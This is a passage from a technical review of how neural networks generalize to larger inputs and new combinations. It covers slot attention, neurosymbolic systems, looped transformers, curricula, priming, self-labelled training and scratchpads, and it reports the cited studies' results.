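| 40 | 99.97% | 1.0 | 40 |

Lengthening the strings from 10 to 25 symbols reduces the total amount of text needed by a factor of more than 300. Beyond 25 symbols, longer strings hardly reduce the number of strings required, so the extra length is wasted. Henry and colleagues also prove that the error depends on the number and length of the strings in this way for some rules and data.

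Henry and colleagues' main learner, Guess & Check, draws random weights until it finds a network that fits every training string. Nobody could train a large network this way, but they use it because earlier work suggests that gradient descent also tends to find solutions that many weight settings produce, and more settings usually produce simple rules than complex ones.

They tested the predictions with ordinary gradient-based training, on tasks such as checking whether all the symbols of an alphabet have appeared. They kept only the networks that fitted their training data perfectly and tested them on strings five times as long. When the training strings were longer, the networks needed far fewer of them. Rules that require a larger transformer also needed more and longer strings, but the size of the trained network mattered less than the theory allows. The bounds can't give a realistic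 training length for a particular task, because they contain very large constants that depend on the numerical precision.

### Networks that can represent only a few rules

Ahuja and Mansouri limited what the network can compute instead of assuming that the learner prefers simple rules. They studied restricted versions of transformers, recurrent networks and deep sets (networks that add up a vector for each part of the input). They proved that networks with the lowest training error extend the rule to longer inputs and new combinations, provided the true rule has the same restricted form and the training data are diverse enough. Looser restrictions require more diverse data. Huang and colleagues note that the transformer Ahuja and Mansouri studied has one layer and uses linear attention instead of softmax.

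Suppose the correct output for a scene is the sum of a fixed value for each object, and the network can only compute sums of this kind. Ten scenes, each with one object of a different kind, then determine all ten values, and therefore the output for any number of objects. If the output is instead a sum over ordered pairs of objects, rows of two objects are enough, as long as they include all 100 ordered pairs of kinds.

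The number of matching pairs is a total of this second kind, so a network restricted to such totals could learn it from rows of two. Yes-or-no labels for whether a row contains a match give less information. Suppose the network gives 1 to each matching pair and 0.1 to every other pair, and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5. It is right on all rows of up to three objects, because any match brings the total to at least 1 and three different objects total only 0.3. But four different objects make six pairs and total 0.6, so it wrongly reports a match. The restriction reduces the number of possible rules, but the yes-or-no labels don't determine the exact pair values.

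### What rows of three objects can determine

Some rules give the same answers as a simpler rule on every row of one, two or three objects, so no method that prefers simplicity can learn them from rows that short.

| True rule | Simpler rule that fits | Smallest row on which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| At least four red objects | Always "no" | 4 objects |
| At least three matching pairs | At least two matching pairs | 4 objects |
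| More than three fifths of the objects are red | More than half are red | 5 objects |
| All ten kinds are present | Always "no" | 10 objects |

In the second case, the two rules differ on a row with two red circles and two blue squares, which has exactly two matching pairs. Rows of three can have only zero, one or three matching pairs.

For the mixed rows of red and blue squares, extending the training rows from two squares to three makes a large difference. The smallest automaton for the rule has four states: no squares yet, only red so far, only blue so far, and both. The networks in that experiment trained on rows of one and two squares. If an empty row counts as a "no", 144 four-state automata fit all of those rows, but only one is right. The others give wrong answers on some longer rows, for example because they leave the "both" state after reaching it. Adding the eight possible rows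 of three squares rules out all 143 wrong automata. The general bound of 2c − 2 gives a length of six here, so it can be far higher than a particular rule needs.

Whether rows of up to three objects are enough to learn the matching rule depends on what the learner counts as simple. An automaton that applies the rule to rows of any length must remember which of the ten kinds have appeared, so it needs 1,024 states for the possible sets and one more for a match. But the smallest automaton that fits all rows of up to three objects has only 57 states. It can return to its starting state after three different objects. A learner that looks for the fewest states would choose an automaton like this and miss the match in a row such as A, B, C, A. It would need rows of up to 11 objects to find the right rule, although the general bound is 2,048.

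A learner that counts could do much better. The program "some kind occurs at least twice" doesn't refer to the row's length, so it doesn't get more complicated as rows get longer. If transformers prefer short counting programs, the matching rule should be among the easier rules for them to extend to longer rows. The theory doesn't specify how many objects would be needed for this to happen under ordinary training.

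The order of the two learners is reversed when the rule is whether the number of red objects is odd. A learner that looks for the fewest states can learn this rule from rows of two objects. No C-RASP program computes the rule, so a learner that looks for C-RASP programs cannot learn it.

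## Can a different architecture solve the problem?

A different architecture can let a network handle larger inputs, though accuracy usually still falls as inputs grow. In most proposals, the network learns a single operation and applies it to every part of the input, or at every step of a calculation, so it can process a larger input by repeating the operation without having to learn a new one. A network with separate weights for each place in the row of shapes has to learn to recognise a red circle separately in each of the seven places, and it can't learn this for places that stay empty in training.

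Applying the same operation throughout an input isn't enough to make a network extrapolate. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in a picture and recurrent networks apply the same update to every symbol, yet both often fail on inputs larger than those in training. The repeated operation must also receive the kind of input it was trained on, and the step that combines its results must still work when there are more of them.

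### Slot attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, designed a network that represents a scene as a set of vectors called slots, ideally one for each object. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each of which includes its position.
2. The program draws a random starting vector for each slot. All slots use the same distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns in training.
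3. A softmax divides each feature among the slots, with larger shares for slots that match it better.
4. Each slot gets the average of the features, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, three times in training.

If M(n, k) measures how well feature n matches slot k, and there are K slots, then

share of feature n for slot k = exp(M(n, k)) / (exp(M(n, 1)) + … + exp(M(n, K)))

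The shares of each feature add up to one, so the slots compete for it. If one slot starts out slightly more similar to a red circle than the others, it gets a larger share of the circle's features. The update then makes it even more similar, so its share grows in the next round. In the published examples, slots still mixed several objects after the first round but had begun to specialise in single objects by the second.

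In ordinary attention, the softmax runs over the parts of the input, so every added part takes weight from the rest. In slot attention, it runs over the slots, so a larger image doesn't shrink the attention weights, although extra slots do. Because all slots share the same parameters and starting distribution, the model can sample more slots at test time than in training. Designs that learn a separate starting vector for each slot can't do this.

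Locatello and colleagues trained the network without labels. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask that marks the slot's pixels, and training makes the combined picture resemble the original. On scenes of up to six objects, the masks from a network with seven slots scored 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well they match the true grouping of pixels. A random grouping scores 0% and a perfect one 100%. Replacing slot attention with an MLP lowered the score to 60.4%.

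The researchers then gave the same network 11 slots and scenes of up to ten objects. They report that segmentation remained strong and that extra rounds of attention helped more on these scenes than on the smaller ones. But the test set included scenes with as few as three objects, so many were of a size the network had seen in training. A second test used only scenes larger than those in training. The researchers trained a network to name the properties of every object in scenes of up to six objects, then tested it on scenes with exactly seven, eight, nine or ten. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of objects increased.

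### The wrong number of slots

Someone has to choose the number of slots, and a bad choice in training causes lasting errors. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) tested 225 combinations of training and test-time slot numbers. Networks trained with far too many slots split single objects into pieces, while those trained with far too few merged some objects and split others. Correcting the number at test time didn't fix either problem.

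Zimmermann and colleagues found that adding slots at test time was mostly harmless if the network had trained with about the right number. They therefore suggest training on scenes with a known maximum number of objects and adding slots later. In *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, however, Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024) trained a standard network with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects. Its segmentation got worse when they gave it more than nine slots.

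Krimmel and colleagues trace the problem to the average in step 4. A slot with 1% of the picture's features can get the same average as a slot with 20%, so the update doesn't reliably indicate how much of the picture the slot covers. They instead add up the weighted features and divide by the total number of features, which keeps this information. A second version learns the scale of the sum during training.

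They trained all three versions on pictures of textured household objects and tested them with 24 slots on scenes of 11 to 23 objects. The table gives the ARI computed without the background, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Objects in training | Slots in training | Average | Scaled sum | Sum with learned scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Up to 6 | 11 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
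| Up to 6 | 7 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Surprisingly, the networks trained on the smallest scenes did best on the largest. The first two rows are almost the same, so the number of objects in training made little difference here. Most of the improvement came from reducing the slots from 11 to 7, perhaps because spare slots in training lead a network to spread one object over several slots.

The sums are less reliable than the average in one respect. Krimmel and colleagues trained five networks of each kind on simpler scenes, and two of the five networks with each new version divided the picture into regions instead of objects. They left these runs out of the average results they published.

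Another remedy, *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), lets the number of slots vary with the scene. It first runs slot attention, then compares each slot with 512 prototypes that the network learned from its training pictures. If several slots are closest to the same prototype, it keeps one and removes the rest. The remaining slots then go through slot attention again. On everyday photographs, this raised the ARI without the background from 38.6% to 40.3% compared with standard slot attention. On videos, it raised the score of another slot model from 49.0% to 67.3%. In one setting with artificial scenes, however, the score fell from 82.7% to 77.6%.

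These tests don't increase the number of objects beyond the training range. Removing duplicates could also hurt performance on the matching rule. If two red circles are closest to the same prototype, the program removes the slot for one of them, and the classifier can no longer detect the match.

In the broadest test of robustness, *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) trained 250 models of several designs on five collections of artificial scenes. Of these, 200 were object-centric and 50 were ordinary autoencoders, which compress the whole picture into one vector. In the one collection where they added objects, segmentation suffered about as much as when a grey square hid part of the picture, which generally had only a small effect.

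Reading an object's properties from its slot was less robust. Dittadi and colleagues trained small networks to do this, then tested them on scenes with more objects, hidden areas or cropped edges. The networks' accuracy generally fell, and retraining them on the changed scenes recovered only a little of the lost accuracy, so the slots had lost some of the information. The published summary combines all three changes, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from adding objects.

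### The network that reads the slots

Even with perfect slots, a classifier still has to combine them to answer the question about the scene. It can fail on seven slots after training on three, for the same reasons as any other network.

*Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) tests several classifiers of this kind. Each training picture contained up to three handwritten digits and was labelled only with their sum. The researchers held out a quarter of the digit combinations to test recombination, and also tested on pictures of four and five digits. The last row of the table shows their own system, DeepObjectLog.

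| System | Familiar combinations | New combinations, up to three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 79.9% | 3.4% | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Slot attention, read by an MLP | 98.9% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 9.8% |
| Slot attention, read by a transformer | 95.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% | 18.4% |
| CoSA, another slot model with a neural classifier | 93.0% | 36.2% | 52.2% | 25.1% |
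| DeepObjectLog | 94.3% | 90.0% | 69.7% | 44.1% |

Slot attention with an MLP was nearly perfect on familiar combinations but got only 13.3% of new ones right, even though they had no more digits. Replacing the MLP with a transformer raised this to 52.3%, so much of the failure came from the network that read the slots. On five digits, the same change improved accuracy by less than the variation between runs. The test doesn't show how many of the five-digit errors came from bad slots rather than from the network that read them.

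Missing labels explain only a small part of the failure. The largest possible sum of three digits is 27. If all digits are equally common, only 5% of four-digit pictures and 22% of five-digit pictures have a larger sum.

Rules that compare objects are harder still. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) trained networks to judge whether shapes were the same, then changed how the shapes looked but not how many there were. Object-centric models could often still separate the shapes, which helped them outperform an ordinary ResNet on the simpler tasks, but they struggled on the harder ones. The hardest task requires comparing the relation within one pair of shapes with the relation within another.

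One model reads slots with a relation network, which applies the same small network to every ordered pair of slots and adds up the results. This design fits the matching rule well because it can compare any two objects, however far apart they are. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of slots, so small errors on pairs that don't match can again add up to a false alarm.

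Puebla and Bowers also describe an earlier result that comes close to testing whether a learned comparison works with more objects. GAMR, a network that shifts its attention from place to place and stores what it finds, learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. Without further training, it was 84.9% accurate at judging whether four shapes formed two identical pairs. The rule also changed slightly, but the result shows that a learned comparison can remain useful when there are more shapes.

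### Supplying the rule

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules. In DeepObjectLog, the network finds and recognises the objects, and a logic program written by the researchers works out the answer from them.

For each slot, the network outputs the probability that the slot contains an object and a probability for each digit. The program for addition needs very few rules. It counts an empty slot as 0 and any other slot as its digit, then adds these values. The same rules therefore work for any number of objects up to the number of slots.

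The program doesn't commit to a single reading of the picture. Suppose there are two slots and the only digits are 0 and 1. The first slot contains an object with probability 0.9, and if it does, the object is a 1 with probability 0.8. For the second slot, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The first slot then contributes 1 with probability 0.72 and the second with probability 0.30, so

p(sum = 2) = 0.72 × 0.30 = 0.216

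If the correct sum is 2, training raises this probability by raising all four numbers. The network can thus learn to find and recognise digits from sums, without labels for single digits or their locations.

On four digits, DeepObjectLog got 69.7% of the sums right, compared with 52.2% for the best neural baseline. On five, it got 44.1%, compared with 25.1%. Its lead was larger in a similar test with playing cards. On pictures with five cards, more than in training, it identified the type of poker hand 78.5% of the time, compared with 44.3% for the best neural baseline.

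The researchers supplied the rules for adding and for classifying poker hands, so these results don't show that a network learned them. The addition rules are correct for any number of digits, so every wrong sum must come from a digit that the network missed, misread or invented. If the three-digit limit meant an average of two digits per picture, the 90% score on new combinations would imply about 81% for four digits and 77% for five, with a constant error rate per digit. The actual score on four digits is only somewhat lower and varied by about 11 points, but the score on five is far lower. The network must therefore have become less reliable at finding and recognising digits in larger scenes.

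The labels also don't fully determine what the symbols mean. On new combinations, 90% of the sums were right but accuracy on individual objects was only 65%, which suggests that some correct sums came from wrong digits. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. If the only requirement is that the digits in the first two of three pictures add up to the digit in the third, a network can meet it by classifying every picture as 0.

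The amount of computation is another limit. If each slot can hold one of ten digits or be empty, seven slots have 11⁷ possible readings, or about 19 million. A program can often avoid listing them all, for example by reusing partial sums, but exact calculation can still require a lot of computation when the rules are complicated.

Neural Logic Machines are an earlier example of a network with a logical structure. Marra and colleagues report that these networks generalised from small training examples to larger ones in sorting and in reasoning about graphs. They also mention a system that combined neural and symbolic training and did better than neural baselines on longer sums and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks.

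### Repeating the same block

A looped transformer applies the same group of layers repeatedly, so unlike an ordinary transformer, it can carry out more sequential steps for longer inputs. *Loop the Loopies! (2026)* summarises earlier work in which these networks generalised well when the number of passes increased with the size of the problem.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines how this works in two looped transformers, each with three layers and no position encoding. In the main task, the input names a starting entity in an artificial knowledge graph, followed by a list of relations. The network has to follow the relations in order and name the final entity. It trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens and got feedback only on the final answer.

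In the first design, the network makes one pass for each input token. One position stores the current entity. On each pass, attention moves to the next token, and the network applies that token's relation to the stored entity. On inputs of 15 tokens, the stored entity was correct after every pass.

To check whether the network used the stored entity, the researchers replaced it with one from another example. The network usually applied the next relation in the original example to the new entity, even at steps beyond the training length. It had learned a reusable step without any labels for the intermediate results.

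This step became unreliable on inputs of 30 tokens. The network was only 5.5% accurate on the 12th to 19th relations. When Liang and colleagues replaced the stored state with the state from a matching 20-token input, accuracy on the same relations rose to 83.6%. The learned step still worked, but the activations it received had deteriorated. A signal that marks the next relation to use also weakened on long inputs, and the network rarely recovered after making an error.

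The second design trains with a number of passes that doesn't depend on the input length. It stores each intermediate entity at the position of the corresponding relation. On a chain of 29 relations, its confidence in the correct entity fell from 0.98 at the 5th step to 0.71 at the 16th. It generalized to longer inputs in three of six versions of the knowledge-graph task, and the first design in all six. The designs also differ in other ways, so the number of passes may not explain the difference in results.

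Whether a network extrapolates also depends on the rule it has to learn. In an arithmetic task, the network multiplies the current number by the next one in the list, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M. The first design worked on longer lists for all five composite values of M tested, but for only one of three primes. When M is composite, some information can be lost along the way. With M = 50, for instance, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31, so it no longer matters which came before. Some successful networks barely represented the early intermediate results.

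In the task most relevant to the earlier failures, the network receives a list of functions, each of which moves it from one state to another. The simplest case is deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, which takes two states and the functions "stay" and "switch". The first looped design generalized to longer lists in every version of this task that Liang and colleagues tested. Looping thus provides the sequence of updates that a transformer with a fixed number of layers lacks.

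*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones (2025)* also found that looped attention did better than a single pass on sequences longer than those in training. But both networks' accuracy sometimes rose slightly with length, so the longer sequences may not have been much harder.

### Position encodings for longer inputs

Changes to position encodings address a narrower problem than compositional failure as a whole: the model has not been trained on positions beyond the training length. The main remedies are to encode only the distance between tokens, leave out position information, or train on a wider range of position values.

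ALiBi, a popular encoding of the first kind, subtracts from each attention score an amount that grows with distance, so nearby tokens get more weight. In Nevermann and Gros's delayed-copying tests, it ranked between rotary encoding and no encoding. Nevermann and Gros also trained transformers on wider ranges of delays, from 0–5 up to 0–50. The transformers trained on wider ranges could copy over longer delays, but the improvement was less than proportional to the range.

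*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) uses the third approach. The method gives tokens randomly sampled position values, which can include fractions, instead of numbering them 1, 2, 3 and so on, so training covers many more position values. If the values come from the same range at every length, they are just closer together in a longer input. The method works with several existing encodings, including rotary encoding and ALiBi, and Shimizu and colleagues report better results on longer inputs.

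These encodings don't add missing steps to a calculation or stop attention from spreading out. Adaptive temperature corrects the spreading only slightly. The encodings should help least when training already covers every position.

### How much the designers build in

An obvious objection is that these designs work because someone has already divided the problem into the right parts. The amount of help varies a good deal:

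| Design | What the designers supply | What training still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | A scene is a set of objects that share one format | How to separate and describe the objects |
| DeepObjectLog | The same, plus the rule for the answer | How to find and recognise the objects |
| Looped transformer | The same step repeats | The step itself |
| Relative position encoding | Distance between tokens matters | Which distances to use |

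The usual reply is that a network needs some built-in assumption, because more than one rule fits the small scenes. An ordinary network's preference for low-degree functions or straight lines is also an assumption, even if nobody chose it for the task.

This seems right, but some assumptions are more useful than others. The assumption that scenes contain objects applies to counting, matching and many other tasks, while a rule for adding digits applies only to adding digits, and someone has to know it first. If we gave DeepObjectLog the matching rule, it would only have to learn to recognise the ten kinds of object. That might be a good way to build a classifier, but it wouldn't show whether a network can learn the rule from small scenes. The looped transformer is better evidence of this, because it learned the repeated step from final answers.

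DeepObjectLog's success depends on how its slots divide the picture as well as on the supplied rules. Colamonaco and colleagues tested a system with the same rules but without slots, and it scored 36% on new combinations of up to three digits, compared with DeepObjectLog's 90%.

Marra and colleagues treat built-in knowledge as a trade-off, because a wrong or overly strict constraint can make a system worse. For example, restricting a network to local patches helped it draw more objects, but the same restriction would stop a classifier from comparing distant shapes.

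## Can different training data or a curriculum solve it?

Researchers can put the missing assumption into the training data instead of the architecture. Their proposals add different amounts of information about larger inputs, and that amount determines whether success on those inputs still counts as extrapolation.

| What training adds | Information about larger inputs | Is success still extrapolation? |
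|---|---|---|
| A new order for the same small examples | None | Yes |
| Written-out steps for small examples | None | Yes |
| Large inputs without labels | Their parts and arrangements | Only for the answers |
| Large inputs that the network labels itself | Their parts and arrangements | Only for the answers |
| A few large inputs with correct labels | Correct answers at those sizes | Only at other sizes |

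### Small inputs first

A curriculum is a planned order of training examples, usually from small to large. Abbe and colleagues used networks' preference for low-degree functions to design one. Their degree curriculum sorts the training inputs by the number of active features:

1. Choose a series of limits, such as 4, 8, 12 and 16 active features.
2. Train only on the examples within the first limit until the loss falls below a threshold.
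3. Move to the next limit and continue with the same network, until training includes every example.

An MLP needed fewer examples to learn parity with the curriculum than without it. With 30 features, it failed to learn the rule without the curriculum, even from 100,000 examples, but learned it with the curriculum.

Starting with small inputs helps because individual features help predict the answer in small inputs but not in large ones. If all 30 features are on or off at random, knowing any 29 of them doesn't help predict whether the number of active features is odd, so training has no partial solution to improve. But if at most one feature is active, the answer is "odd" whenever a feature is active. The network can learn this simple function first and then extend it with products of more and more features.

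However, small inputs may be scarce. Among 100,000 random strings of 30 features, only about three have four or fewer active features. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better when the trainer can generate small inputs on purpose.

The degree curriculum speeds up learning, but it doesn't make the network extrapolate, because its last stage includes inputs of every size. According to a theorem in the same paper, if training stops at three active features out of seven, the lowest-degree solution has an average squared error of more than 400 over all inputs. The correct answers are 1 and −1, so a network that always outputs 0 has an error of only 1.

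If several rules fit the small training inputs, presenting those inputs in a better order can't determine which rule is correct, because a rule that fits them in one order fits them in any order. The order can affect which rule the network learns, but the inputs don't distinguish the rule that is right for seven objects from the others.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) compares training on a single length, on a mix of lengths, and from short to long, using tasks that involve remainders. At twice the longest training length, transformers performed close to chance under all three regimes. Gradually lengthening the training inputs helped Li and colleagues' lookup network, but that network also trained on much longer inputs.

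### Large inputs without labels

Large graphs are often easy to collect but expensive to label. Yehudai and colleagues, who had linked failures on large graphs to unfamiliar neighbourhoods, designed an extra task that trains a network on those neighbourhoods. For each node, a program builds a tree with the node at the top, its neighbours on the next level, their neighbours below them, and so on. The network has to predict how many nodes of each type are on each level. The program can calculate the correct counts from the graph itself, so the training is self-supervised, meaning it needs no human labels.

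The networks first trained on this task and then learned to classify small labelled graphs. Across the seven collections of real graphs, average accuracy on large graphs rose from 63.5% to 67.5%. Accuracy on small graphs averaged 70.0%, so the extra task closed more than half of the gap. Training on both tasks at once gave no real improvement, and four other self-supervised tasks lowered average accuracy.

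The improvement is hard to interpret because the more common label differs between small and large graphs. In five of the seven collections, the improved network still did worse than a program that always gives the more common label for large graphs. Choosing that label requires knowing some of the answers, but a network can gain several points just by giving it more often.

The extra task also failed to solve two of the simplest problems, counting edges and giving each node's degree. Unlabelled graphs can make a neighbourhood familiar to the network, but it takes some labels to determine which answer belongs to that neighbourhood. In the synthetic tasks, adding one labelled large graph improved the results significantly. This fits the edge-counting example, where one graph with a new ratio of nodes to edges determines both weights. In the real collections, accuracy rose as the researchers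 added one, five and ten labelled large graphs. With ten, the self-supervised task no longer made much difference.

### A few large inputs with labels

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), Jelassi, Wu and colleagues measured how many large examples a network needs. They trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits. The networks were nearly perfect at this but got every product wrong when the first number had six digits.

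The researchers then made 50 of the 5,000 first numbers in the training set 35 digits long, a method they call priming. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both 5-digit and 35-digit numbers. With fewer than 25 long numbers, priming failed. The count of long numbers needed for 90% accuracy grew slowly with the size of the training set, from 30 in a set of 1,000 to 100 in a set of 100,000.

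Mixing the long numbers into the training data from the start worked much better than training on them afterwards. A network trained first on short numbers and then only on long ones needed about 1,000 long numbers and lost the ability to multiply five-digit numbers.

The fifty long numbers probably gave the network far more than fifty labeled examples, because the program seems to have drawn a new multiplier each time a number came up. If so, the network would have trained on about 75,000 long problems with correct answers before it mastered them.

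Priming also didn't teach the network a rule for all lengths. After priming with 35-digit numbers, it could handle 35 digits but no other new length. Priming with even lengths worked only for even lengths. To cover every length from 6 to 35 digits, Jelassi and colleagues needed 500 long numbers, a tenth of the training set, and the network then scored above 95% at each length.

If we primed a network with labelled rows of seven shapes, we would also have to test it on rows of five and six, because a high score at seven alone could mean that it had learned to handle rows of three and rows of seven separately.

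### Training on the network's own answers

Self-labelled training uses correct labels only for small inputs. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used the following procedure:

1. Train a network on small inputs with correct labels.
2. Generate slightly larger inputs and record the network's answers.
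3. Add these inputs and answers to the training set and continue training.
4. Repeat the process with the next size.

A small transformer started with sums of up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order. Each round of training added one digit, and after enough rounds the model was nearly perfect on sums of 100 digits. Another transformer went from copying strings of 10 digits to copying strings of more than 120.

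The procedure as a whole extrapolates, because nobody supplied correct answers for sums of more than 16 digits. The final network doesn't have to extrapolate, because it has already trained on sums of almost every length in the test. Lee and colleagues describe the method as an automated form of priming.

Training a network on its own answers to slightly longer problems works only if the network is already accurate slightly beyond its training range. Networks don't meet this condition when they multiply without intermediate steps, so Lee and colleagues had the network write out partial products. A network that falls to chance one step beyond its training range, as on the nested questions about coloured letters, would produce no useful labels. The first step is also larger relative to the training range for small scenes. Going from 16 digits to 17 makes a sum 6% longer, while going from three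 objects to four makes a scene a third larger.

### Errors and filters

Some of the network's labels are wrong, and training on them produces more wrong labels in the next round. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. On harder tasks, they had to filter the labels to prevent it.

| Task | Starting range | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in the usual digit order | 10 digits | Collapsed after a few rounds | Over 98% up to 70 digits |
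| Multiplication | 5 × 5 digits | 13.7% at 6 × 6 digits | Nearly perfect up to 9 × 9 digits |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 steps | Collapsed | Worked up to 30 steps |

One filter removes answers that are much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because wrong answers often leave out digits or steps. The other is a majority vote. For multiplication, the researchers trained five networks from different random seeds and kept a label only if at least four agreed. This raised label accuracy for 5-by-6-digit products from 31% to 93.3%. For mazes, a vote worked about as well as a program that checked whether each path was valid.

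Lee and colleagues added false labels to the reverse-addition data to find out how much error the process can tolerate. Accuracy held until the errors reached a certain level, then collapsed. That level was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more damage than random answers. Later rounds rarely corrected old mistakes. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples fell as training continued, because the network memorised the wrong answers.

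Filtering is harder for a classifier because a single label has no length to check. Voting is also less informative when there are only two possible answers, because any two wrong answers match, whereas two wrong products in multiplication rarely match digit for digit.

Voting can still work if the errors are independent. With five networks that are each right 70% of the time, at least four would agree on 56% of inputs, and 94% of those labels would be right. But networks trained on the same small scenes may share their mistakes. In the ConceptWorld test, they mistook mixed rows for single-colour ones. Five networks that had learned the low-degree solution to parity would label every larger input "odd", so voting would keep all the wrong labels.

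### Doubling the length

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that self-labelled training works for a one-layer transformer on certain tasks. In these tasks, the network receives a starting state and a list of operations, and writes down the state after each one.

If a network doesn't train on labels it generated itself, how much longer its lists can get depends on the operations in them. On a dial with six positions, for example, exactly one of the six possible turns leads from any given position to any other. For tasks with this property, training on short lists is enough for the network to handle much longer ones.

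Another task is to track one card as five cards are shuffled. For any starting place and any ending place, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move the card from one to the other. Because of this overlap, the network puts some attention on the wrong entries in the list, so it handles lists only up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

Self-labelled training can reach long lists if each stage multiplies the length the network can solve by a fixed factor. In each stage, the network trains on its own written steps for lists of length 2ᵏ and can then solve lists of length 2ᵏ⁺¹. Four stages take it from lists of 4 operations to lists of 64. The proof guarantees this doubling up to the longest list the set-up allows, and experiments with shuffles of five elements showed the same progress.

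### Combining answers for smaller parts

A program can also split a large input into parts, let the network answer each part, and combine the answers into a label for the whole. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to extend route-finding from one room to 13 and addition from 7 digits to 23. Labelling the larger input without splitting it led to little or no progress on either task. Lee and colleagues succeeded with direct labels for addition, but they lengthened the numbers by one digit per round instead of two and needed a filter when sums were written in the usual digit order.

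The quality of the starting network matters a lot. One that solved 99.4% of single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that solved 79.9% of single rooms reached only 19.4%.

Correct answers for the parts can still give a wrong label for the whole. To add 1160 and 2245, the program adds 11 + 22 and 60 + 45 and writes the results side by side. This gives 33105 instead of 3405 because the program ignores the carry between the blocks. Shin and colleagues removed all sums with such a carry from the self-labelled data. The network could still solve these sums in the test, possibly because it had learned to carry within blocks.

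Filtering didn't solve the third task, finding the longest run of one symbol in a string. Joining 01111 and 11200 makes a run of six 1s, but the longest run in either part is four. Removing such strings removes the wrong labels, but also the longer runs that the network needs to learn. The network's accuracy fell to nearly zero on joined strings whose longest run was three symbols longer than any run in either part.

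The matching rule has the same problem. Suppose a program splits a row of seven objects into three and four, and labels the row "yes" if either part contains a match. It misses every match between the two parts. On random rows, five out of six "no" labels would be wrong, even if the network made no mistakes. If the program instead checked all 21 pairs and answered "yes" when any pair matched, the designer would have supplied the matching rule itself, which the network was supposed to learn.

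Gaps in the training data also limited Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model that learned to write chains of text-processing commands. It was trained on combined labels for chains of up to four commands and tested on chains of two to six. It averaged 88% when every command in the test chain had appeared in some training chain, but 46% when none had, even though it had learned each command by itself.

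Imperfect combined labels can still prepare a network for reinforcement learning. A transformer trained on chains of one and two string operations never produced a correct answer for chains of five, so it received no rewards to learn from. After brief training on combined labels, 77% of them correct, it improved steadily with reinforcement learning. But the rewards depend on the correct answers for chains of five, so this last stage is no longer extrapolation.

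### Writing out the steps

A scratchpad adds intermediate steps to short training examples instead of adding longer examples. For parity, an example might include the running answer, "odd" or "even", after each bit as well as the final answer. Many wrong rules that produce the right final answers on short strings don't produce the right steps.

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested scratchpads with LaMDA, a family of Google language models. They tried scratchpads both with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and with prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the model's input. The tasks were parity and finding the final value of a variable in a short program.

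| Method | Familiar lengths | Longer inputs | Better with larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and prompting | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting and scratchpad | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |
| All three | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect on parity only | Yes |

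Ordinary fine-tuning failed on longer inputs for models with 244 million to 64 billion weights. Fine-tuning with a scratchpad failed too. On strings longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which are the same as in short strings. The extra bits apparently made it harder for attention to find the right one. Padding all strings to the same length helped but didn't solve the problem.

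Prompting worked better when Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a series of coin flips. Given a few short worked examples, the largest model could write out solutions for up to 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. Each flip had a number and a person's name, and the written steps repeated both, which probably made the next flip easier to find than the next bit in a plain string.

### Scratchpads since 2022

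Later results are mixed. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested scratchpads on a classification task, labeling logical statements true or false. Some models learned to write a formal proof first, and others learned to answer directly. Both kinds trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were tested on statements with longer proofs.

Writing proofs generally helped on varied statements with relatively short proofs, especially in larger models, but it hurt on two narrower families of statements. One was based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two). Proofs of these statements can be extremely long, and models that answered directly did up to 50 percentage points better.

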